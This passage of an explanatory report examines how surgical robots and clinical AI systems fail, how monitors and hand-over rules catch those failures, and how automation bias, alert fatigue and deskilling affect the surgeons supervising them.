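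Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, found much larger effects from removing a surgical drape, a change that a surgeon might not notice. Their robot grasps the loose end of a surgical thread and pulls it out of the way, as an assistant does after each stitch. They trained four kinds of policy on 160 demonstrations with a blue drape around a silicone pad. Removing the drape exposed the table and the laboratory clutter.

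Diffusion Policy fell from 13 successes in 20 attempts to 2. In the other 18, the arm didn't start, wandered off or repeated the same movement. ACT fell from 10 successes to 2, mostly because it reached to the wrong depth. The remaining two policies were vision-language-action models, which start from a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. They did better, falling from 15 to 10 and from 13 to 8.

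Which type of policy works better seems to depend on the task and the training data, so a result from one operation is weak evidence for a hospital considering another. Mazza and colleagues tested the smaller of those two models and a newer relative of the larger one on bowel. Both failed all 20 attempts in familiar conditions, while plain ACT succeeded in ten. The Seoul group's vision-language-action model never completed the approach in the simulator.

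How a surgical robot fails matters as well as how often. A surgeon can see at once that an arm is wandering, but an arm that moves smoothly to the right place and then goes a centimetre too deep appears to be working correctly until the last moment. A policy that keeps making plausible attempts in unfamiliar conditions may therefore be more dangerous, even if it succeeds more often, than one that fails completely.

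Wang and colleagues also tried their best policy with a surgeon sewing the silicone pad. It handled 23 of 25 stitches (92%), a higher rate than in the controlled test. The surgeon could move the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant. That is a fair way to test a helper, but it measures how well the robot and surgeon work together rather than the robot's performance alone.

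### Detecting a failure as it happens

Nobody can list every unfamiliar condition beforehand, so researchers are also building monitors that raise an alarm when something goes wrong. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one on successful demonstrations only, so that it learned how the image normally changes after a given movement. During an operation, it compares each new image with what the last few images and commands would normally lead to, and scores unusual images highly.

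To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded 19 successful runs of each task, noted the highest score in each, and used the largest of the 19. If the next successful run resembles those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. The calculation doesn't estimate how many failures the monitor will catch, and it no longer holds if the hospital changes the camera or treats a different type of patient.

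The team tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with artificial tissue. The policies succeeded in 80 test runs and failed in 320, in 20 different ways. The table compares the new monitor with some alternatives. The two that check only the policy's intended movements used policies with both cameras, and the others used a camera mounted near the instrument tip.

| What the monitor checks | Failures caught, out of 320 | False alarms, out of 80 | Examples of what it missed |
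|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the picture changes as it should after the robot's movements | 306 | 2 | 7 of 20 rings not lined up with their post |
| The same, but without knowing the movements | 267 | 3 | 9 of 20 cases in which the arm didn't move as commanded; 8 of 10 frozen cameras |
| Whether the current observation looks unusual | 198 | 2 | All 20 sideways drifts while holding a ring; 18 of 20 slipping rings |
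| Whether three separately trained policies disagree | 103 | 2 | All 40 slipping needles and rings |
| Whether one policy's possible next movements are widely scattered | 94 | 0 | All 40 failures while pulling tissue aside |
| Whether a general vision-language model judges that the task is failing | 57 | 13 | All 20 dropped needles |

Three other monitors caught between 13 and 135 failures with the same camera but missed every sideways drift with the ring. Disagreement between policies, a popular warning sign, worked poorly here. When simulated blood covered the view in the needle task, the three policies never disagreed enough to raise an alarm, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. The vision-language model was the worst overall but caught 15 of the 20 misaligned rings, two more than the best monitor. It also raised false alarms in 13 of the 20 successful runs of that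 task, often enough that a surgeon would soon switch it off.

The best monitor caught 96% of all failures, but it did less well on those the policy produced unaided, which are the ones a hospital would meet. It caught 79 of those 90 (88%), compared with 227 of the 230 (99%) that the researchers provoked, for example by making the gripper open.

The position of the camera mattered even more. With a fixed camera further away, the same monitor detected only 148 of the 320, or 46%. It missed all 40 insecure grasps and all 20 dropped rings. An endoscope isn't quite like either camera, but it usually views the instruments from a distance, and cameras near the tips are often impractical. Until someone tests the monitor with an endoscope, 46% is probably the better guide to keyhole surgery.

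The monitor took about a second on average to raise the alarm for the failures it caught with the closer camera. In the three rabbits, the current flowed for three to five seconds, so an alarm one second after the current started would have come when part of the cut had already been made. The monitor only gives a warning, and someone still has to decide what the robot should do next.

None of the 20 failure types was a well-executed action on the wrong structure. The monitor checks whether the picture changes as it did in successful demonstrations. If a robot placed a clip neatly across the common bile duct, the picture might change exactly as it does when a clip closes on the cystic duct, in which case the monitor would not raise an alarm.

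## When the machine should hand over, and whether the surgeon catches its errors

When a monitor raises an alarm or a fixed limit stops a surgical robot, the surgeon usually takes over. A hand-over transfers a decision, or control of an instrument, from the machine to a person. It reduces harm only if the person is likely to do better than the machine by enough to justify the interruption.

### When a hand-over is worth its cost

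Let *p* be the probability that the machine gets the next decision wrong, and *q* the probability that the surgeon would. An error causes a loss *L*. Handing over has a cost *c* of its own, such as distraction or extra time under anaesthetic, measured in the same units as *L*. The expected losses are

- if the machine decides: *pL*
- if the surgeon decides: *qL* + *c*

The machine should hand over when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *c*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives

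*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

Suppose the surgeon gets 1% of such decisions wrong, and we assign a loss of 5 to a hand-over and 1,000 to an error. The machine should then hand over when its chance of error is above 0.01 + 5/1,000, or 1.5%. If its chance of error is 2%, the expected loss is 20 if it stays in charge and 15 if it hands over. If its chance of error is 1.2%, the figures are 12 and 15, so it should carry on even though the surgeon is slightly more accurate.

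*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a more general version, in which the penalty assigned to the expert's decision can depend on the patient and on what the expert decides. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that an older version, Chow's rule, assumes the expert is always right. That assumption sets *q* to zero, which lowers the threshold in the example to 0.5%, so the machine hands over many decisions it should have kept.

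The rule requires the surgeon's error rate on the case at hand. In a badly inflamed abdomen, *p* might be 8% and *q* 9%. The threshold is then 9.5%, so the machine keeps the decision, but an 8% chance of cutting the wrong duct is unacceptable whoever decides. The formula compares only two options. A usable version also has to include calling a colleague, X-raying the ducts, and removing part of the gallbladder while leaving the dangerous area alone.

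The penalty for handing over, *c*, also changes during an operation. Before a clip applier closes, handing over causes a short pause. Halfway through cutting an artery, *c* might be 50, which raises the threshold in the first example to 6%. Engineers should therefore put the check just before each irreversible step, when stopping does little harm.

### Why the machine's own estimate fails on unfamiliar cases

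The machine usually has to estimate *p* itself. A network's score works as a probability only if, for example, about 98% of the cases it scores at 0.98 turn out as predicted. Builders can check this on the cases they have collected, but nobody has established how often a score is wrong for an image unlike any of those.

A network's confidence can also mislead on familiar images. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks are systematically overconfident, and points out that any hand-over rule based on their confidence has the same flaw. If the true chance of error is 5% but the network estimates 1%, the machine continues when it should hand over, because the estimate is below the 1.5% threshold.

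Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, measured how much worse this gets with a new kind of image. They trained five networks to separate diseased from normal tissue in pictures taken inside the gut, and averaged the five scores. From the average score *s* they calculated an uncertainty called entropy:

*H* = −*s* log₂ *s* − (1 − *s*) log₂(1 − *s*)

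Entropy is 1 when the probability *s* is 0.5, and about 0.08 when *s* is 0.99. The networks were right on 96.6% of a random sample from the collection they were trained on. Their accuracy fell to 68.3% when the test images had different pixel dimensions from the training images. Of the quarter of the answers with the lowest entropy, 85.2% were right.

The networks got about 15% of their most confident answers wrong on the unfamiliar images, compared with about 3% of all their answers on the familiar ones. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the networks tested on unfamiliar images had only 837 images to learn from, against about 5,400 for the others. But whatever the cause, a hospital would face the same problem, because low entropy did not mean a low chance of error.

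Adjusting the confidence scores with labelled images from the new source can partly correct them. In the same study, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to less than four, but it did not make the networks any better at telling disease from normal tissue. A hospital can make this adjustment for a new camera, but hardly for a rare arrangement of the ducts, because it won't have enough examples.

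A model can remain fairly confident even when it has never learned the right answer. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a model trained on four of five breast tumour subtypes and then tested on the fifth. Its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, doubled from 0.133 to 0.271 on the new subtype, but complete indecision between the four subtypes it had learned would give at least 1.4.

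### What abstaining has achieved

A system abstains when it returns no answer and passes the case to a person. This works well on familiar kinds of cases. The breast cancer model was right on 78.7% of all cases, but its accuracy was 88.6% on the 70% of cases it was most certain about and 93.9% on the most certain half.

The largest clinical test here is in breast screening. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 Dutch mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. For each mammogram, a network estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty was low, the network's answer stood. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram, as they normally would. The researchers set the thresholds using half of the women and tested them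 on the other half.

The network's predictions were certain for 38% of the mammograms. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and recalled nearly the same number of women. The AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for the rest, so the uncertainty measure identified the harder cases. The certain predictions caught 85.4% of cancers, slightly fewer than the radiologists' 88.9%.

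Verboom and colleagues applied the method to old records, and both halves of the data came from one screening programme, so the result can't show how well the uncertainty estimate would work with an unfamiliar scanner. Some evidence across sites is encouraging. The brain-tumour paper cites a study by Fidon and colleagues in which a fail-safe mechanism improved a network's outlines of fetal brains on 540 scans from 13 centres. But the paper also describes medical uses of abstention as comparatively few.

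Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that includes the true one at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. A machine could hand over whenever the set holds more than one answer. The guarantee resembles the false-alarm calculation for Huang and colleagues' robot monitor, and fails in the same way if the cases change. Even when the guarantee holds, the sets may not be much use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with several experts' labels for each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the right class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely. A surgical system that added unlikely ducts in this way would hand over far too often.

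A simple written check can catch some unfamiliar situations before a robot's policy starts. In the live rabbit operations, Yee and colleagues compared six measurements of the starting position with the range in the surgeon's demonstrations. The policy completed the operation in three rabbits. All six measurements were within range for one of them, but only four were for each of the other two, so leaving the range was not a reliable sign of failure there. A check that required all six to be within range would have prevented two of the three successes.

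### How often surgeons accept a wrong suggestion

A surgeon watching the machine might still catch its errors when it fails to hand over. Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, which STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises. They showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

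Whether a suggestion was right therefore had only a modest effect on whether the surgeons accepted it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite having evidence against it. Some of the 43 acceptances may not be examples of this, because a surgeon might have chosen the same wrong line unaided. But an error that nobody stops has the same effect on the patient whatever the reason.

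The overlays were mock-ups and the frames were static. In an operating theatre, a surgeon can move the tissue and trace a tube to see where it goes, which should make wrong suggestions easier to spot, but she is also busier and under more pressure, which should have the opposite effect. The three published percentages imply that about 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far too many for a product. With a sample of only 71, the true acceptance rate for wrong suggestions could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 72%, even if the surgeons' answers were all independent.

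As an illustration, apply the two rates to a better machine that makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong:

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong suggestions | 12 | 8 |
| 980 correct suggestions | 754 | 226 |

The surgeon prevents at most eight errors and rejects 226 correct suggestions. She loses some time if she then takes a second look and cuts in the right place. But if she cuts somewhere harmful in more than eight of those 226 cases, or about 3.5%, the patients would have been safer without her supervision. Meehl and his colleagues found the same problem with experts who overrule a good formula too often.

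Surgeons would have good reason to accept more suggestions from a machine that was right 98% of the time, so they would probably accept more of the wrong ones too.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust in AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

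| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This suggestion system was simulated too, so the figures can't be used as error rates for a real product.

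Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they count something else. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The automation bias rate was 7%, counting only cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after bad advice. Overall, the experts performed better with the advice. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a worry for surgery.

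Doctors also accept wrong output from real systems. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting in 10%.

A language model may also give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 complicated heart surgery cases, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so their first ratings were too generous more often than too harsh.

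Surgeons may still do better with the machine than without it. In the pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainees identified the surface of the gallbladder more precisely with the overlay than without it, and chose safer places to start dissecting. Without the overlay, they were only 62% accurate at identifying the surface, although a typical participant had taken part in more than 60 gallbladder operations.

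A randomised trial with live operations could show whether the benefit outweighs the harm. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists one with 70 participants, due to finish in July 2026. The trial uses one model that colours safe and unsafe zones on the screen and another that assesses the three parts of the critical view. Seventy participants may be enough to show whether surgeons dissect in safer places, but they are far too few to show an effect on an outcome as rare as duct injury.

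### When most alarms are false

Surgeons can also dismiss a correct warning, and they learn to do this if most of the machine's warnings are wrong. Suppose that in 10,000 operations a surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct 50 times. The duct alarm sounds in 45 of these operations and in 10% of the others. That adds 995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 is genuine. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year would hear about ten alarms annually, with a genuine one roughly every two years.

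After too many false warnings, people start dismissing warnings without considering them, a habit called alert fatigue. The best evidence comes from prescribing software that applies written rules. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier studies by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These figures are 20 years old and come from very different systems, so a hospital should count its own overrides. A high rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because overriding a false alarm is correct.

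If the surgeon in the example dismisses 80% of alarms, whether genuine or false, the alarm prevents nine of the 50 errors. A less sensitive setting might sound in only 35 of the 50 dangerous moments and in 1% of the other operations, so about one alarm in four would be genuine. If that persuaded her to heed every alarm, it could prevent 35 errors. In that case, a committee that compared products by sensitivity alone would choose the setting that prevents fewer errors.

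Some doctors, by contrast, find written alerts hard to override. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel, a hospital doctor in Illinois, recalls colleagues starting antibiotics because an alert had suggested an infection, even though the patient's condition didn't clearly support one. Brodkin replies in the same article that doctors under strain also miss things when there are no alerts, and that alerts leave a record a hospital can learn from. Both give opinions from experience, and neither reports how often these things happen.

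An alarm can also mislead by staying silent. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* counts failing to act because the system gave no alert as automation bias. In the example, the alarm misses five of the 50 dangerous moments. A surgeon who has come to take silence to mean it is safe to proceed may check less carefully in those five than she would have without an alarm.

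### How long it takes to regain control

A supervising surgeon can catch a robot's mistake only if there is time. In two of the rabbit operations, the current flowed for barely three seconds, and the monitor from Huang and colleagues would have taken about one second of that. If the surgeon then needed two seconds to react, the cutting would have been over or almost over.

A surgeon may need more than two seconds to take over from the machine. Researchers have measured take-over times much more thoroughly for cars than for surgical robots. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so without an emergency. A surgeon at a console may already have her hands on the controls, but she also has to work out what the instrument is holding and what it has cut.

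Even when a machine should hand over control, the hand-over can end in disaster. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings were no longer reliable. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up. The plane stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted in their final report that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

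The *q* in the hand-over rule must therefore be the error rate of someone who has just taken over, often by surprise, which may be much higher than that of someone who has been operating all along. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, in a commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, argues that surgeons and robots need a shared awareness of the situation and clear communication of the surgeon's intentions. For example, a robot could show the surgeon which duct it is about to clip and wait for her approval. She could take as long as she liked to decide, but the overlay experiment suggests that she would approve many wrong choices.

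### Does the surgeon lose the skill to take over?

A surgeon who rarely operates without help may become worse at operating unaided. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

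Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. Critics doubt that explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Each period lasted only about three months, a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill.

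The fall is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect workload or a change in patients rather than a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for months and then test everyone without it. The existing study gives hospitals a good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be in surgery, where the skills are different.

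*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the expert's fixed reliability in the hand-over rule with reliability at time *t*, so the machine defers when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right at that moment. In the earlier example, if the surgeon's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the threshold rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. The machine then hands over fewer decisions, so she gets less practice, and her error rate may rise again. Each change in the threshold is correct given her current skill, but together they could leave a hospital with nobody able to take over when the machine fails completely.

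*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well without guidance. The paper warns that constant step-by-step prompting may get a trainee through an operation without teaching the anatomy, though it also says that decision support need not cause a loss of skill. The same test would give a hospital the up-to-date *q* that the rule needs.

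### Which remedies have worked

In one trial, described in the newsletter AI-Rx, training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice from a language model. The 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases, and these physicians still tended to follow it. Because all 44 took the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

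Explanations also did little to offset a model's bad advice in a large experiment. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps added to explain the advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

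Making people think before they see a system's answer has worked better than showing them the answer with an explanation, though this was tested outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some. They also liked the more effective designs least, so busy surgeons might look for ways around them. With the duct alarm, the surgeon could point to the cystic duct before the overlay appears, and a disagreement would then prompt a second look.

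Of the remedies for alert fatigue, ranking warnings by severity has the clearest evidence. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals whose systems used the same drug knowledge. One showed all alerts in the same way, and its doctors accepted 10% of them. The other interrupted doctors only for the more serious alerts and blocked the most dangerous combinations, and its doctors accepted 29%. Doctors accepted 34% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 100% at the second, because the second hospital's system did not let them proceed without changing the order. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

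*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists further proposals, including stressing that a person remains accountable and showing users how uncertain the output is, but doesn't report tests of them. It also suggests teaching users when a system is reliable, which requires first finding out when it fails.

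## How to set the level of trust from the known failures

On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked Twitter users to suppose they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Would they want the AI surgeon to be illegal? *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reproduces the question and a reply from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who asked about the other 10%. She pointed out that if the AI's training data came mostly from white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients.

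No such machine exists, but hospitals face the same problem whenever they consider a black box, a system whose workings people can't follow, either because they are too complicated or because the manufacturer keeps them secret.

### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation, provided someone has tested it properly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive operation for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain how it works, some patients will suffer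 from avoidable errors.

London asks for more than a single cure rate. He wants developers to compare a system with usual care in prospective trials, and hospitals to use it only for the task tested in those trials, much as regulators license a drug for particular conditions.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change as they take in new information, which weakens the comparison between the two. London does ask hospitals to keep checking accuracy as conditions change. This is a reasonable reply, but checking results reveals a new failure only after it has affected some patients.

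Other critics say that patients benefit from an accurate output only if doctors interpret it well, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand may help patients more. This could vary by product, and a trial that tests the doctor and the machine together can show whether it is true of a particular one.

### Should the machine be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that hospitals usually have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on records whose entries have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped more, because the team could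 find and correct mistakes in the data and then make better predictions.

Her main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

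According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if the company published it. So a hospital can't assume it can inspect a product just because people wrote its rules.

A readable model also makes it easier to allow for facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a surgeon with an unreadable risk score couldn't tell whether it already took the low-joining duct into account.

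Rudin does not think a second program that explains the black box solves the problem. If the explanation always matched the original model, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a recent review, adds that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

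She suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require makers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The ban would apply to Hinton's surgeon only if someone had built a readable one that also cured 90% of patients.

The best objection is that surgery depends on images and movement, where complex networks have a large advantage. Rudin replies that engineers can build some readability into image networks without losing accuracy, and that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her work was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so her experience is weak evidence about a robot that handles tissue. But her weaker proposal would take little work, and a committee needn't wait for a law. It can ask the maker of any risk score how well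 a readable model did on the same patients.

### Trusting a process that nobody can read

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing a black box's results without understanding how it reached them. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If software calculates a dose of chemotherapy, for example, the evidence for its reliability could include

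- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data;
- checks that the results don't depend on an arbitrary choice in the model;
- its record of successes and failures in use;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the program and are trying to be safe, so they can't decide what to do from its reliability alone.

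They also argue that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem to the program that explains the black box, which is itself opaque. This is a good argument against explanation software, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's preferred models, which need no second program to explain them.

Véliz and colleagues object that an algorithm can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. They imagine a factory whose pollution causes severe cancers nearby. An algorithm learns to favour a serious diagnosis in doubtful cases from that area. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still favours the serious diagnosis, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. They say that only randomised trials would expose the problem, because it is hard to tell afterwards that a particular patient didn't need the operation.

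"Only" is probably too strong. A hospital that knew about the factory could compare diagnoses from that area before and after the factory closed. But the hospital would first have to know that the algorithm used patients' addresses this way, and a black box makes that harder to discover.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to their critics that trust comes in degrees and that the list of evidence can grow to include, for example, a measure of the system's uncertainty. They also expect doctors to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough. This makes their theory more flexible, but they don't say how much trust a given amount of evidence justifies, or for which patients.

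### How knowing the failures raises 90% to 96%

Suppose Hinton's machine cures only 20% of patients in one group, perhaps those with tumours in an unusual position, who make up one-tenth of all patients. The human surgeon cures 80% of every group. To cure 90% of patients overall, the machine must cure about 98% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers cured would be as follows.

| | Machine treats everyone | Human treats everyone | Human treats only the difficult tenth |
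|---|---|---|---|
| 900 other patients | 880 | 720 | 880 |
| 100 patients with unusual tumours | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Total cured | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | 960 (96%) |

Sending the difficult tenth to the human cures 60 more people without any improvement to the machine. If nobody can tell beforehand who is in that tenth, the cure rate stays at 90%. Sending a random tenth to the human as a precaution would lower it to 89%.

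Hospitals usually won't be able to identify the group perfectly. If a scan picks out 80 of the 100 difficult patients but also wrongly picks out 90 of the others, sending all 170 to the human gives a cure rate of 93.2%. The scan remains useful until it wrongly picks out about 270 patients, when the harm to those wrongly moved from the machine to the human cancels out the gain to the difficult patients.

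The benefit also depends on the human succeeding where the machine fails. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* considers a scenario in which severity explains all the failures. The human fails on the most severe 20% of cases and the machine on the most severe 10%, so no patient would do better with the human. Knowing which patients the machine would fail wouldn't help anyone choose between the two, though it might spare some patients a pointless operation.

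The human's 80% is also an average over many surgical teams. Some may cure more than 90%, and others may do well only with large tumours. A hospital with enough results for each team can match each patient to a particular team or to the machine. However, a single team may have too few failures to show a pattern, while a machine that runs the same software everywhere builds up results faster. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, a Spanish-language discussion of Hinton's question, also makes the choice depend on the patient, particularly on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

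So a hospital with this machine should use it for most patients and leave the unusual ones to the human surgeon. It should also check that the surgeon still cures 80% after a year of operating on only those patients, a tenth as many as before.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the usual account of how much people should trust a machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on the machine when they shouldn't, and too little leads to disuse, in which they reject good help. Lee and See think trust matters most when the system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for people to understand the machine completely.

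Their account also covers how finely people adjust their trust to the situation. A surgeon who gives Hinton's machine 90% trust for every patient is right on average, but she trusts it far too much with an unusual tumour and slightly too little with an ordinary one. Calibrated trust, as this report uses the term, matches the machine's reliability on the kind of case at hand.

People can more easily judge when to trust a machine if its errors follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested this with a game in which players and a simulated AI judged whether objects on a production line were defective. Players could accept the AI's answer or work out the right one themselves, which took longer. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, so accepting made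 money on average only if the AI was more than 80% likely to be right.

The researchers varied the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets wrong from those it gets right. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description covers it, such as "wrong on blue squares". It is stochastic if the AI gets only some of the blue squares wrong, apparently at random. Players found it easier to learn when to overrule the AI if the boundary was parsimonious and not stochastic. Their performance also depended on how many features they had to track.

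A surgeon can do better with a less accurate machine if its errors are easier to predict. For example, one machine might be right 95% of the time, with errors that nobody can predict, while another is right 92% of the time, with all its errors in an easily recognised tenth of cases. If the surgeon takes over that tenth and gets 90% of it right, she and the second machine together are right 99% of the time. With the first machine, she can't tell which cases to take over, so accuracy stays at 95%.

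In a separate study of updates, Bansal and colleagues found that a new version can be more accurate overall but make errors on cases the old version got right, which can mislead users who had learned to trust it on those cases. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalising them during training. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that few earlier studies have compared how well people cope with different error patterns.

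Surgeons would find it much harder than the players to learn a boundary from experience. The players found out after each decision whether they had been right, but surgeons rarely get quick feedback when they misidentify a duct. Someone has to find the boundary through testing and describe it to surgeons in terms they can use during an operation, such as "unreliable if the gallbladder is badly inflamed".

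### Rating each failure

In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an expert panel described trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. That definition suits a committee, which can decide what a machine may do but can't control how much a surgeon trusts it.

Engineers often score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The result can be misleading. A fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while a nuisance with scores of 2, 8 and 5 gets 80. A committee will do better to keep the ratings separate and to add two more:

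1. **Severity:** What happens to the patient if nobody intervenes?
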